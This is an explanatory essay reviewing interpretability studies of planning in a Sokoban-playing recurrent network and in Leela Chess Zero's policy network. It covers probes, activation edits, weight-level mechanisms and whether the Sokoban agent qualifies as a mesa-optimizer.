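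In one level, the first draft of the plan takes a box down a corridor to the nearest target. The route is short, but the box would block the corridor, which the agent has to get through to push the box onto its target and to reach another box. Over the next few ticks, a longer route for the box replaces the arrows in the corridor. In another level, the arrows lead two boxes to the same target for three ticks. One of these boxes can't reach any other target, and by the fifth tick the arrows lead the other box to a different target.

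Behavioural tests cannot detect abandoned drafts like these, and Bush and colleagues take them as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. However, these are selected examples, with no count of how often the network replaces an unworkable draft or spoils a good one. A draft can also disappear without any comparison between routes. The network might simply erase an arrow wherever the agent cannot get behind the box, and another route could then form in its place. Such an agent would still be planning by Bush and colleagues' definition, but the third claim, that it compares alternative plans, would be false.

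Bush and colleagues also changed some levels while the agent was playing. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the agent formed a new route in all five examples. When removing a wall opened a shorter route, the agent changed its plan in only three of five. A program that kept comparing routes would have found the shortcut every time. They conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops working on them.

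For a more systematic measurement, they gave the agent five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks, at the start of 1,000 levels. The F1 score rose over the 15 ticks in every layer. This score compares the plan with what the agent later does, so a plan for a losing route would also score well if the agent followed it. They describe the rise as the plan getting better, and at least some of it probably is, because the agent also solves more levels after thinking steps.

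Another experiment relates the agent's plans to how much thinking time it needs. In these levels, a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and loses the level. When the corridor was two squares long, the agent solved at least half the levels without thinking steps. To solve at least half, it needed two thinking steps when the corridor was ten squares long and three when it was fourteen. In the longest corridors, the probes show that the agent initially plans the push that blocks the corridor. A planned path then extends back from the far end, and once it reaches the entrance, the agent plans to push the near box out of the way.

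A heuristic that spreads marks across the board one square at a time would also need extra time in the same pattern. The probes show that the agent spreads predictions of its own moves, so it is looking ahead. But a single path growing back from the far end is enough to explain the change of plan, and these levels don't require the agent to compare two solutions.

Bush and colleagues also examined how the plans emerge in training. They saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps and trained new probes on each copy. Copies with more readable plans tended to gain more from extra thinking time on 1,000 medium levels. This fits the idea that the plans produce the gains, but a network gets better at many things early in training, so the correlation is weaker evidence than results from changing the plan directly.

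### Making the agent take the longer route

To change the plan, the experimenters reused the probe's weights. They added the weights for the value they wanted to the numbers stored at a square:

g′ = g + w_k

This raises the probe's score for that value by w_k · w_k, which is always positive, so the probe will shift towards the new answer whether or not the agent acts on it.

They tested this on two sets of 200 hand-made levels, each made from 25 designs in eight rotations and reflections. In the first set, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by a short route or a long one. In the second, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short route or a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the NEVER vector to the squares of the short route at every step. They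 also added a direction vector to the first square of the long route until the agent entered that square or pushed the box off it. A trial counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Layer edited | Long agent route | Same, random probes | Long box route | Same, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
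| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes are untrained, with vectors scaled to about the same size as the trained ones. They worked surprisingly often, and their results on the agent's route varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across five probes. Disturbing the squares on the short route apparently sometimes diverts the agent, regardless of what the vector represents. The clearest result is therefore for box routes in the last layer, where trained probes succeeded in 80.6% of trials and random ones in 4.1%.

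Bush and colleagues apply the direction vector to only one square of the long route. In the examples they show, the probes find arrows along the rest of the route a few steps later, so the network seems to have filled in the rest of the plan itself. This makes it less likely that the edit just forced one move after another. When they left out the NEVER edits, the success rate fell, much more for the agent's route than for the box's.

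All these edits make the agent play worse. Another experiment made it play better on 200 levels with blocked-corridor traps like those above, none of which it solves without thinking time. The experimenters added the vector for "the agent will enter here" at the mouth of the corridor, as if the agent had already planned the path backward from the far end to that point. This was highly successful in the middle layer, and the agent pushed the near box aside and solved the levels. Editing the representation of a later move changed the present move, as it should if that representation is part of a plan. Together with the detours, this is good evidence for the second claim, that the network's representations of future actions drive its choice.

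The same experiment suggests that the layers play somewhat different roles. In the middle layer, editing the near box's planned direction worked no better than using random vectors. In the last layer, the box edit worked much better than the agent edit. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between its plans in or just after the middle layer, and that by the last layer it is too late to detect a new one.

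### The same test on standard hard levels

Hand-made levels offer the agent a clear choice between two routes, which ordinary levels rarely do. Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests on their own DRC(3,3), using the hardest of the standard level sets. Their probes read all three layers at once and reached F1 scores of 86.4 out of 100 for box directions and 72.3 for agent directions. The box-direction probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

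They also edited the memory more carefully. Where Bush and colleagues always add the same vector, Taufeeque and colleagues make the smallest change that lifts the probe's score to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h · p)

Here h is the memory at the square and p is the probe's vector for the desired direction. If the score h · p is 12 and α is 30, the edit raises the score by 18. If the score is above 30, the edit leaves it unchanged. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

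Editing the direction of a box changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that in many failures, the intended push would have got the box stuck, for example against a wall it would later have to leave. They therefore added a best-case measure, for which they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without an obvious deadlock. The best-case success rate was 82.5%.

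The best-case rate of 82.5% does not show that the agent was rejecting only the bad pushes, because three independent attempts with a 49.3% chance each would succeed at least once 87% of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the edits may also have failed because they changed only the square where the box currently stood, while the rest of the memory still held the old plan and contradicted the edit. The 49.3% rate is still far too high to be an accident, and it confirms the second claim on levels that nobody designed for the purpose.

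Editing agent directions worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% at best, although the same edits succeeded in up to 98.8% of trials on the hand-made levels. The levels probably explain much of the difference. On the hand-made ones, the agent could choose its path without affecting any box, and the edits covered the whole short route at every step. On hard levels, the agent's path depends mostly on which box it is going to push. Both groups of researchers concluded that the network plans mainly in terms of boxes and works out the agent's path from the plan for the boxes.

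The agent also tends to recover once the editing stops. On an almost empty board, Taufeeque and colleagues steered a box along a roundabout route for four steps. From the fifth step, the agent worked out a shorter route and followed it. So the edits change the current plan but not the process that generates plans, which still favours short solutions. Changing the agent's goal would require altering that process.

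### Other networks and another game

The DRC's grid-shaped memory suits Sokoban unusually well, so a ResNet, which has no memory between moves, is a useful comparison. Bush and colleagues trained one with 24 blocks of layers. The box plan became easier to read up to about the tenth block, and the agent's path up to about the sixteenth, which suggests that the network works out the box plan first. Edits worked very well in the first block after the researchers quadrupled the size of the vectors. The probes were more accurate in later blocks, so the block where a plan is easiest to read may not be the best place to change it.

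Taufeeque and colleagues found similar results in the ResNet they trained. Their box probe scored 84.5 when reading every layer, nearly as high as on the DRC, and predicted 80% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Unlike the DRC's plan, the ResNet's did not improve over the first few moves, because the ResNet has to rebuild it from scratch at each move. The ResNet solves 59.4% of medium levels, compared with 76.6% for the DRC. Networks without recurrence can therefore also have readable long-range plans, but those plans are not necessarily good.

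There is much less evidence from a second game, Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on the game and found little sign that it represented agent approach direction, the concept that had worked in Sokoban. After some experimentation, they found that a one-square probe could read whether the agent would visit a square within the next 16 steps. The plans seemed to lead to a nearby objective, such as a power pill, and the agent often changed large parts of them, perhaps because the ghosts kept moving. The researchers suspect that this new concept is only correlated with what the network represents, and they did not try any edits. For this game, the evidence supports the first claim at most.

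In October 2026, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) used the Sokoban findings to test AI systems that do research. Du and Chung, who also worked on the original study, gave a trained Sokoban agent to a group of six AI agents running on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The AI agents had to find out whether the network forms internal plans and how these guide its behaviour. They had no web access and did not receive the published results, which Du and Chung had divided into 11 findings: four about probing, four about how plans form, and three about editing them.

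Their system, Station, lets the AI agents choose their own research directions and publish papers for one another. Over three runs, it recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings, or 75.8%. It did best on probing and missed the finding that plans grow from both ends. Two other research systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%. An automated grader judged which findings each report had recovered. An author of the original study, who did not know which system had written which report, agreed with 64 of the 66 judgments.

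This was a test of the AI agents, so it is better evidence about them than about the network. It is also some evidence that other investigators can find the plans without instructions. The 2025 paper may have been in the models' training data, but that is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the two weaker systems ran on the same models. Finding the plans again in the same kind of Sokoban agent is no evidence about other networks. The failure to find that plans grow from both ends is little evidence against it, since a system that never drew the arrows tick by tick would not have seen it.

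### Whether the agent scores competing plans

Neither study found the agent choosing between two plans it held at the same time. In a later version of their paper, Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans, evaluate them and select the one with the highest value. They had earlier thought that its behaviour suggested search.

One of their reasons is the missing correlation with the number of positions that A* explores. Another is that the researchers looked for the values such a search would assign to different plans and saw no sign that their probes were reading them. During training, the network learns to estimate its future reward, and a probe on a whole layer can account for at least 97.7% of the variation in this estimate. If the network scored each route separately, those scores might appear on the squares along the route,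 but one-square probes accounted for only 41.0% to 79.2% of the variation, depending on the layer.

They suggest a simpler explanation for the whole-layer result. The agent receives the same small penalty for every step, so the number of squares it will visit almost determines its reward. A probe can estimate that number by adding up the arrows in the plan. In that case the value would be a consequence of the plan, and the network would not need the value to choose a plan.

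This is a reasonable argument against one kind of search, but the probes could have missed others. The reward estimate covers the agent's whole future, and a network could compare two routes for a single box by another measure, such as how strongly each is represented. The direction probe would not reveal this comparison, because it gives only one answer per square. If the memory at a box's square held both "left" and "up", the drawing would show only the stronger of the two.

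The editing experiments come closer to testing whether the agent compares routes. When the experimenters suppress the short route, the agent takes the long one, as it would if it had been comparing the two. But the network may have built the long route only after the edit blocked the short one. To establish that the agent compares them, an experimenter would need to find both routes in the network's memory before the edit, and then show that strengthening or weakening either one changes which route the agent takes.

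On this evidence, the first two claims hold for the Sokoban agent, and the third remains open. The fourth claim requires an objective that ranks the plans. The probes did not find one, so the fifth claim could not be tested by replacing it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* bases its claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer on an examination of the weights.

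## Working out the Sokoban agent's planning algorithm from its weights

A probe can decode a plan from a network's memory without showing how the network produced it. In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues looked for the planning procedure in the weights of the DRC(3,3) agent from their earlier studies. They presented a revised version at the ICLR conference in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Activations change from level to level but the weights stay the same, so an explanation based on the weights should also apply to levels that nobody has examined.

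### One direction per channel

The agent's memory consists of 96 *channels*, 32 in each of its three layers. Each channel is a grid of activations laid out like the board. Taufeeque and colleagues examined all 96 by hand and found that many of them represent a single direction. In a box-right channel, for example, a square has a strong activation if the agent will later push a box right from there. Twenty channels represent box directions, ten represent the agent's directions, and another 29 combine several directions. They call these 59 the *path channels*. Of the other 37, eight represent the next action, eight mark targets, boxes or the agent, and 21 have no clear label.

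The channels were easy to overlook because many are offset from the board by a square or two, and some use strongly negative numbers where others use positive ones. To check the labels, the researchers predicted each channel's activations from the current board and the agent's future moves. For box channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66% with the real activations. Predictions from the current board alone averaged 21%, so these channels contain much more than a copy of the current board.

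Some levels require more than one channel per direction. If the agent is going to push one box right from a square and later push another box down from the same square, the network keeps the first move in a *short-term* channel and the second in a *long-term* one. The researchers measured the channels' accuracy by AUC, which here is the chance that a square where the move will happen has a stronger activation than a square where it won't. Short-term box channels score above 95% for moves up to ten steps ahead. The long-term channels cover later moves, and together they stay accurate up to about 50 steps ahead.

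After the first push, the second move has to get from the long-term channel to the short-term one. The network's update rule explains how this happens. Leaving out a part that matters less, the new activation h at a square is

h ≈ o · tanh(μ + i · j)

where μ is a constant, and the network computes i, j and o afresh on each run from the board and from activations at nearby squares. The number j lies between 0 and 1 and works like a valve, since i has almost no effect when j is close to 0. As long as the short-term channels hold "right" at the square, they keep the valve for "down" nearly closed. Once the agent has pushed the first box, filters that detect the agent and boxes in their new positions erase "right" from the plan. The valve opens, and "down" moves into the short-term channel.

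The remaining steps from plan to action are fairly simple. To push a box down, the agent has to stand just above it, so the network copies the box-down plan into an agent-down channel, shifted up one square. Other channels then pick out the direction at the agent's current square, and a final set spreads it across the whole board for the output layer to read.

### Growing routes from both ends

The network starts each level with an empty memory, so it has to begin its plan from the picture. The first layers, called the *encoder*, have no nonlinear steps, so the researchers could multiply the layers' weights together into single filters, each nine squares wide, that map the picture directly onto the path channels. The filters for box-right mark a few squares to the right of each box and a few squares to the left of each target, which are the likely first and last parts of a route.

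*Plan extension kernels* then lengthen these pieces. A kernel is a small grid of weights, here 3 by 3, that determines how activations around a square in one channel affect that square in another channel, or in the same one. Some extension kernels carry a route forward from the box, and others carry it backward from the target. In a corridor of nine squares with a box on square 1 and a target on square 9, the agent has to push right from squares 1 to 8. If the encoder marks squares 1, 2, 7 and 8, and each run of the network adds one square at either end, the box-right channel fills in like this:

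| Runs after the encoder | Marked squares |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 7, 8 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 |
| 2 | 1 to 8 |

The table simplifies the process, because the real kernels pass on activations of varying strength. A second type of kernel lets routes turn corners by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's, for instance from box-right to box-down. These turning kernels have smaller weights than the straight ones, so a route usually continues straight until something stops it.

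At a wall or a target, other parts of the network add negative activation, which cancels what the extension kernels would otherwise add to the next square. Taufeeque and colleagues describe these kernels as a *transition model*, a representation of what each action does. The description is reasonable because the kernels encode that a box pushed right moves one square to the right, and the negative activation keeps most impossible pushes out of the plan.

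The same kernels also remove routes that fail. Because they pass along negative numbers as well as positive ones, a strongly negative activation at a wall can travel back along the route that led there. The researchers demonstrated this on a 20-by-20 level. A route growing backward from the target reaches a junction where it can continue upward or turn left, and the straight kernels extend it upward. It hits a wall, turns, and hits another wall. Negative activation then spreads back to the junction and weakens the upward branch, and the left branch grows until it joins the route coming from the box.

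When the researchers forced the activations near the second wall to be positive, the network kept the bad branch and planned a route through the wall. This is good evidence that the negative activations cause the backtracking, at least on this level.

### Choosing between two equally good routes

The network also needs a way to choose between two routes that both work. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with one box and one target, where pushing the box down then right takes as long as pushing it right then down. They followed the activations at each tick. Each step has three ticks, and steps and ticks are both numbered from zero.

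| Time | What happens in the box channels |
|---|---|
| Step 0, tick 1 | Both routes are already visible, and "down" and "right" have similar strength at the box |
| The next three ticks | The kernels lengthen both routes, straight ahead and around corners |
| Step 1, tick 2 | "Down" has won at the box's square |
| Step 2, tick 1 | The routes finish growing |

"Down" wins because each direction's short-term channels strengthen their own activation at a square and inhibit the other directions' channels. Suppose, with made-up weights, that each direction's new activation is twice its own minus the other's, kept between 0 and 1. Activations of 0.52 and 0.48 become 0.56 and 0.44, then 0.68 and 0.32, then 1 and 0, so even a tiny lead is enough to suppress the other direction. In the real network, "down" strengthens itself slightly more than "right" does, which breaks the tie. Long-term channels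 are not part of this competition, so they can hold a later move in another direction.

To test this explanation, the researchers set the kernels connecting the box-down and box-right channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active and the network did not settle on either.

The network holds two alternatives at once and discards one, and cutting a specific connection stops it from choosing. The probe studies lacked this kind of evidence. A more direct test would be to strengthen "right" slightly at the box's square and see whether the agent takes the other route, as the mechanism implies it should.

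The table also shows that the network settles the direction at the box two ticks before the routes finish growing, so it can't be choosing by comparing two complete plans. Both routes are equally good here, so the early choice does no harm. On other levels, choosing too early might do harm, which would fit the greedy mistakes the agent makes on its first few pushes.

### Tests of the account

One level can illustrate a mechanism but can't show that the agent generally relies on it, so Taufeeque and colleagues ran a broader test by disrupting the agent's memory on medium-difficulty levels. At each step, they replaced the activations in a group of channels with those the network would compute from the previous picture, starting with an empty memory. The channels still received recent information about the board but lost anything the network had built up over several steps.

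Disrupting the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To compare equal numbers of channels, the researchers also disrupted a random 37 of the path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%, about four times as much as disrupting the 37 other channels. So the path channels hold most of the work that the agent carries over from one step to the next. This doesn't test whether the agent uses the particular algorithm, because disrupting these channels would also lower the solve rate of any other method that stored its plan in them.

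They also edited the channels to make the agent take a different action and compared the results with those of the probes from Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels spread over the board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels only | 86.3% |
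| Agent path channels only | 53.2% |
| Memory, using the 2024 box probe | 82.5% |
| Memory, using the 2024 agent probe | 20.7% |

The first two rows are unsurprising, since these channels sit just before the output. Editing channels worked only slightly better than editing with the probe for box directions, with overlapping margins of error, but much better for agent directions. Both probe figures are best-case rates, and the averages were much lower. The channel edits use a similar best-case measure, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but the 2024 study used hard levels and the channel edits appear to have used medium ones.

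The researchers think the agent path channels did worse than the box channels because they determine the move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included pushes.

The original network fails a 40-by-40 version of the backtracking level because its plans fade after 10 to 15 squares. Scaling up the kernel weights let it solve the level, which has 16 times the area of the boards it trained on. A simplified example shows why this could help. If each square received 80% of the activation of the one before, only 3.5% would be left after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the share to 96% per square, leaving 54% after 15 squares. The paper's main text gives the scaling factor as 1.4, but an appendix credits the solution to a factor of 1.2 and shows the agent stuck in a loop at 1.4, so 1.2 is probably correct.

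I find this more convincing than another accurate probe. The researchers used their account to work out why the network failed on a level, then fixed the failure with a simple change to the weights they had identified. But they had built the level for this purpose, and the result is stronger evidence about how routes grow than about how the network chooses between them.

Taufeeque and colleagues then looked for the same structures in four more DRC(3,3) agents, trained from different random starting weights. Labelling every channel by hand again would have been slow, so they wrote a program that labels a channel if it predicts a particular kind of future move with an AUC above 95%. On the original network, the program found the box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7%, so its counts are approximate. It found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each new network, including short-term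 and long-term ones. All four networks had kernels that extend routes forward and backward. The inhibition between directions was less uniform, and the researchers report the typical pattern in "most networks".

This makes it unlikely that the first network learned its method by chance. But all five networks have a grid-shaped memory, which makes it natural to store a plan as a map, so the result doesn't show how often a network with another architecture would learn the same method.

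Training data from the original network add a date for the inhibition. The researchers compared how strongly each direction reinforces itself with how it affects the others:

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

The result is +1 if each direction strengthens itself and inhibits its rivals, and −1 if it does the opposite. It rose from about −1 to +1 between 10 and 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the way through a run of 2 billion. The benefit of thinking steps also appeared early in training. This is consistent with the benefit depending on this mechanism, though many other things change in the network during the same period.

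### The claim to have found a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues also claim to have shown that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, because they can point to the network's planning process and to a learned value function. They note that nobody had an example of a mesa-optimizer in 2019, and they consider the regression transformers of von Oswald and colleagues "hardly agentic".

Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a system to search through possible plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented in the system. The level with two equal routes shows that the agent has candidate plans. The third of the five claims, that a network compares alternative plans, therefore holds for this agent when the alternatives are routes for a single box, at least on levels like that one.

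These candidates are smaller than those a conventional Sokoban program considers. A* explores complete arrangements of the player and boxes, so it can compare "A first, then B" with "C first, then A". Taufeeque and colleagues note that the agent's memory has no single state for the whole arrangement and that the network treats each box separately. It is still unknown whether the agent ever compares two complete solutions to a level.

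The case that the network evaluates plans is weaker but still substantial. The researchers argue that the strength of a path channel's activation works like a value function, which in ordinary search estimates how good a position or plan is, so that the same activations hold both the plan and its score. Walls lower the strength of a route that runs into them, the kernels spread this loss along the route, and the inhibition between channels favours the stronger route. The network could also add or subtract activation for other reasons, such as a rule of thumb about which target to use for which box.

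But the path channels' values "do not capture plan length at all", as Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge, even though the agent lost 0.1 points with every step in training. The agent usually takes a shorter route because that route connects to the target first. If two routes grow by one square per tick at each end, a route of four squares connects after two ticks and a route of eight after four. By the time the longer route is complete, the agent has already settled on the shorter one.

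The researchers treat this as a harmless difference between what the agent values and what training rewarded, and so as a mild case of the mismatch that worried Hubinger and colleagues. The same fact also supports the reading that the agent has no objective concerning length, only a process that tends to produce short routes. Turning kernels are weaker than straight ones, so if the preference comes only from which route connects first, the agent should sometimes choose a longer, straighter route over a shorter one with many turns, which an agent that compared lengths would not do.

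The Sokoban agent's method resembles breadth-first search, which extends every route one step at a time and returns the first to reach the goal, without comparing lengths. Nobody denies that breadth-first search is search, so there is good reason to call the agent's method search in a loose sense. But neither method has an explicit objective, because the preference for short routes comes from the order of the steps, and there is no stored length that someone could edit to get long routes instead.

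The channels that mark the targets are another candidate for the objective, but they record where the targets are, much as the cheese channels in the maze network recorded where the cheese was. Editing them would probably send boxes elsewhere, because routes grow backward from the targets and stop when they reach one. The goal of putting boxes on targets is built into how the kernels and filters respond to these marks, and no one has found a representation of that goal that the network reads.

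The agent's explicit estimate of its future reward is not a good candidate either. Taufeeque and colleagues still think it probably comes from counting the squares in a plan the network has already formed.

The fourth claim requires a quantity that ranks the plans, tracks their worth across many situations, and changes the ranking when someone edits it. The strength of the path channels meets the first requirement, and the editing results largely support the third. The strength fails the second because it reflects only whether a route runs into trouble, not how long the route is. The network is therefore a planner that compares alternatives in a limited way, but it is a mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense only on a generous reading of "explicitly represented". Nobody has tested the fifth claim, and it is hard to see what an experimenter would replace to test it.

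Taufeeque and colleagues have described the algorithm in different ways. In slides for their ICLR talk, they define search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. They conclude that the network is a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", but describe its evaluation as "sort of a value function". The first version of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* had "learned search" and "value function" in its title. The later title and abstract use neither phrase and refer to a "planning-like algorithm".

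### The earlier finding of no explicit search

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the agent does not choose among several plans by their value. They had found no sign that it held two plans in memory at once, and no mechanism for deciding between them. The later weight analysis found both, correcting the earlier study on these points.

The earlier negative results fit this mechanism. The 2024 probes looked for each plan's value by trying to predict future reward, which in a successful solution depends mainly on how many steps the agent takes. The path channels do not track this reward, so the probes were bound to do poorly. The lack of correlation with A* is also unsurprising, because the network extends many routes in the same tick.

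Only the narrowest form of the 2024 conclusion remains, which is that the agent does not pick the plan with the highest predicted value. This still seems true, unless the strength of an activation counts as a prediction of value. Taufeeque and colleagues say that a plan's effective value is an equilibrium the network settles into, rather than a number assigned to a variable.

Published responses to the 2025 claim are hard to find. The closest public discussion took place in 2024, after Taufeeque and colleagues called the network a mesa-optimizer in a forum post about its behaviour. One commenter pointed out that Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires search, and asked for evidence that the network spent its extra thinking time on search rather than on more elaborate processing of the current board. The path channels largely provide that evidence, since the extra ticks demonstrably lengthen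 and prune routes made of future moves. Another commenter had long considered the network one of the best examples of a mesa-optimizer. The reply called it a really good candidate but said it remained to be seen how good. A third commenter doubted that the network would behave as though it were maximising any consistent quantity, and the weight analysis partly supports that doubt.

*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, the post that began this line of research, used the term even more loosely. It describes a maze network from early 2023 that fills in dead ends, much as DT-Net does. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but says its range of goals is too limited to be very useful for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. The Sokoban agent is a much better example because it has rival routes and a way to choose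 between them. However, its range of goals is also limited. It can plan for any arrangement of targets, but nothing in the mechanism would let it plan to keep boxes away from them.

### What remains unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their work as a partial reverse-engineering. They left 21 channels unlabelled, more than a fifth of the total. They are confident that these channels affect the agent's actions only through the short-term path channels, which predict the next move almost perfectly. But they report that the unlabelled channels sometimes matter and that the agent seems to use them on harder levels.

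The most important gap is how the agent decides the order in which to push the boxes. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves a second, and returns to the first, which can save steps. The researchers can't explain how or when it switches. Much of Sokoban's difficulty comes from boxes getting in each other's way, so a large part of the agent's skill remains unexplained. In the earlier example where thinking time led the agent to start with box A instead of C, the known mechanism explains how each box's route forms but not how the agent came to put A first.

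Some of the agent's choices also look arbitrary. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can change which plan it follows, even though the new plan is no better. Routes also tend to grow towards boxes and targets, rather than in every direction, when these are within 10 to 15 squares of each other, and the reason is unknown as well.

The clear patterns for extending routes appear when the researchers average over many kernels, but they note that most individual kernels connecting one box-down channel to another do not show the ideal pattern. Averaging is reasonable if these channels work together on the same plan, but it could hide other things the kernels do. The simplified update rule also leaves out one part of the memory, called the cell state. When the researchers replaced the cell state with an average at the start of each step, performance fell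 by 21%. Averaging out i, j, o or h left the agent unable to solve a single level, but 21% is still too large to ignore in a complete explanation.

Filling these gaps by hand would be slow, and the slides propose the network as a test case for automating such work. Du and Chung assigned AI agents to a similar Sokoban network. The agents probed for roughly the right concepts but had trouble using them to make effective edits or explain the mechanism in more depth.

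Other networks may have learned quite different algorithms. Bush and colleagues note that Sokoban is especially well suited to searching from both ends, and that agents that plan this way are still very rare in reinforcement learning. Sokoban's targets are visible from the start, so an agent can plan a route backward from them. In chess, a network isn't given the final position to work back from, and an opponent chooses every second move.

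## Tracing future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. Jenner and colleagues examined its *policy network*, the part that suggests moves rather than evaluating positions, to see whether it looks ahead even without the engine's usual tree search.

### The network and its training target

The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2 model. It was Leela's strongest officially supported network when the project began, though its developers already describe it as an older version in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024).

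The network treats the 64 squares of the board the way a language model treats words. Each square has its own list of 768 numbers, which every layer updates, and attention heads can carry information between any two squares. At the end, the network scores each move using only the numbers for the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves on the squares they involve.

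The training data came from games that Leela played against itself with tree search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* explains that the policy network learns to predict, for each position, how the search divided its visits among the possible first moves. If the search visited move A 600 times, B 300 times and C 100 times, the correct output is 60%, 30% and 10%. Training therefore rewards the network for predicting in one pass the result of a long search. Looking ahead and very good heuristics would both help with this.

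In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach with a different teacher, Stockfish 16, a conventional chess engine that uses search. They trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters on 15.3 billion of its move evaluations. Their largest network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (fast) games against humans on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues call this grandmaster level, but *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) uses "master" for networks of this kind, arguing that "grandmaster" goes beyond the evidence.

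This network does not choose its move in a single forward pass. It runs once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and a program then plays the move with the highest predicted value. That is a small external search, one move deep. Leela's policy network does choose in one pass, and it did about equally well in the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran:

| Player | How it chooses | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
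|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's policy network | One pass | 1777 | 56.1% |
| Leela's policy network | One pass | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | One pass per legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's value network | One pass per legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with tree search | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |

Ruoss and colleagues describe their Leela network as convolutional, but its name and dimensions match those of the transformer that Jenner and colleagues studied. Tree search still adds more than 500 points, so whatever the policy network does internally is a poor substitute for it.

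### Puzzles and altered boards

A strong player can handle many positions without calculating, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where look-ahead should matter. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation. In their main example, White sacrifices a knight on the square g6, a black pawn captures it, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. They count each player's turn as one move, so the checkmate is the third move. If the network looks ahead, information about the rook landing on h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6.

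The researchers used a much weaker Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, to filter the puzzles. They dropped a puzzle if the weaker network gave any of the moves the player had to find a probability above 10%, or if the full network gave any of them a probability below 50%. They also dropped it if the weaker network gave the opponent's reply a probability below 50%, because a less predictable reply would leave no single third move to look for. This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set.

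Activation patching also needs a second board for each puzzle. The researchers generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece. A candidate had to cut the full network's probability for the winning move to less than 10% while barely affecting the weaker network's. They chose the passing candidate that changed the weaker network's move probabilities least. In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6, on the same file as h4.

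The weaker network stands in for shallow heuristics. If an alteration misleads the full network but not the weaker one, the full network must be responding to something the weaker one does not detect. It could be responding to the consequences of a later move or using a more refined heuristic, so the filter makes look-ahead easier to find but does not rule out a heuristic explanation.

### Information on the square of a later move

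Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time and measured how much the log odds of the winning move fell. The log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

In the early layers, the altered square mattered most, because it is the only place where the two inputs differ. In the late layers, the square where the first move lands mattered most, because the output layer reads the move's score there. Both results follow from the architecture. Surprisingly, the third move's landing square became important in the middle layers. In the example, that square is h4, where nothing happens until White's next turn.

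In layer 10, patching this square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. A move that began at 50% has log odds of 0, so its new probability would be

1 / (1 + e^1.88) = 0.13

or 13%. A move that began at 90% would fall only to 58%, so an effect of this size does not always change which move the network plays.

For comparison, the researchers found the most important of the 61 other squares in each puzzle. The average effect of these squares was 0.55, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%. This comparison is demanding because it uses whichever other square matters most in each puzzle, whereas the third move's square is fixed in advance.

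The square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues are not sure why. The replies in these puzzles are usually obvious, and hiding the opponent's best reply from the network would not make the first move look any worse.

### Attention heads that link the moves

If information on h4 affects the decision to play on g6, some part of the network must move it from h4 to g6. To find it, the researchers patched the network's 360 attention heads one at a time. L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect.

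For each position, a head computes a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers that determine how much information each square receives from every square. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest number in L12H12's table was the one for information moving from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this one number to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 to zero together had a much smaller effect. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one.

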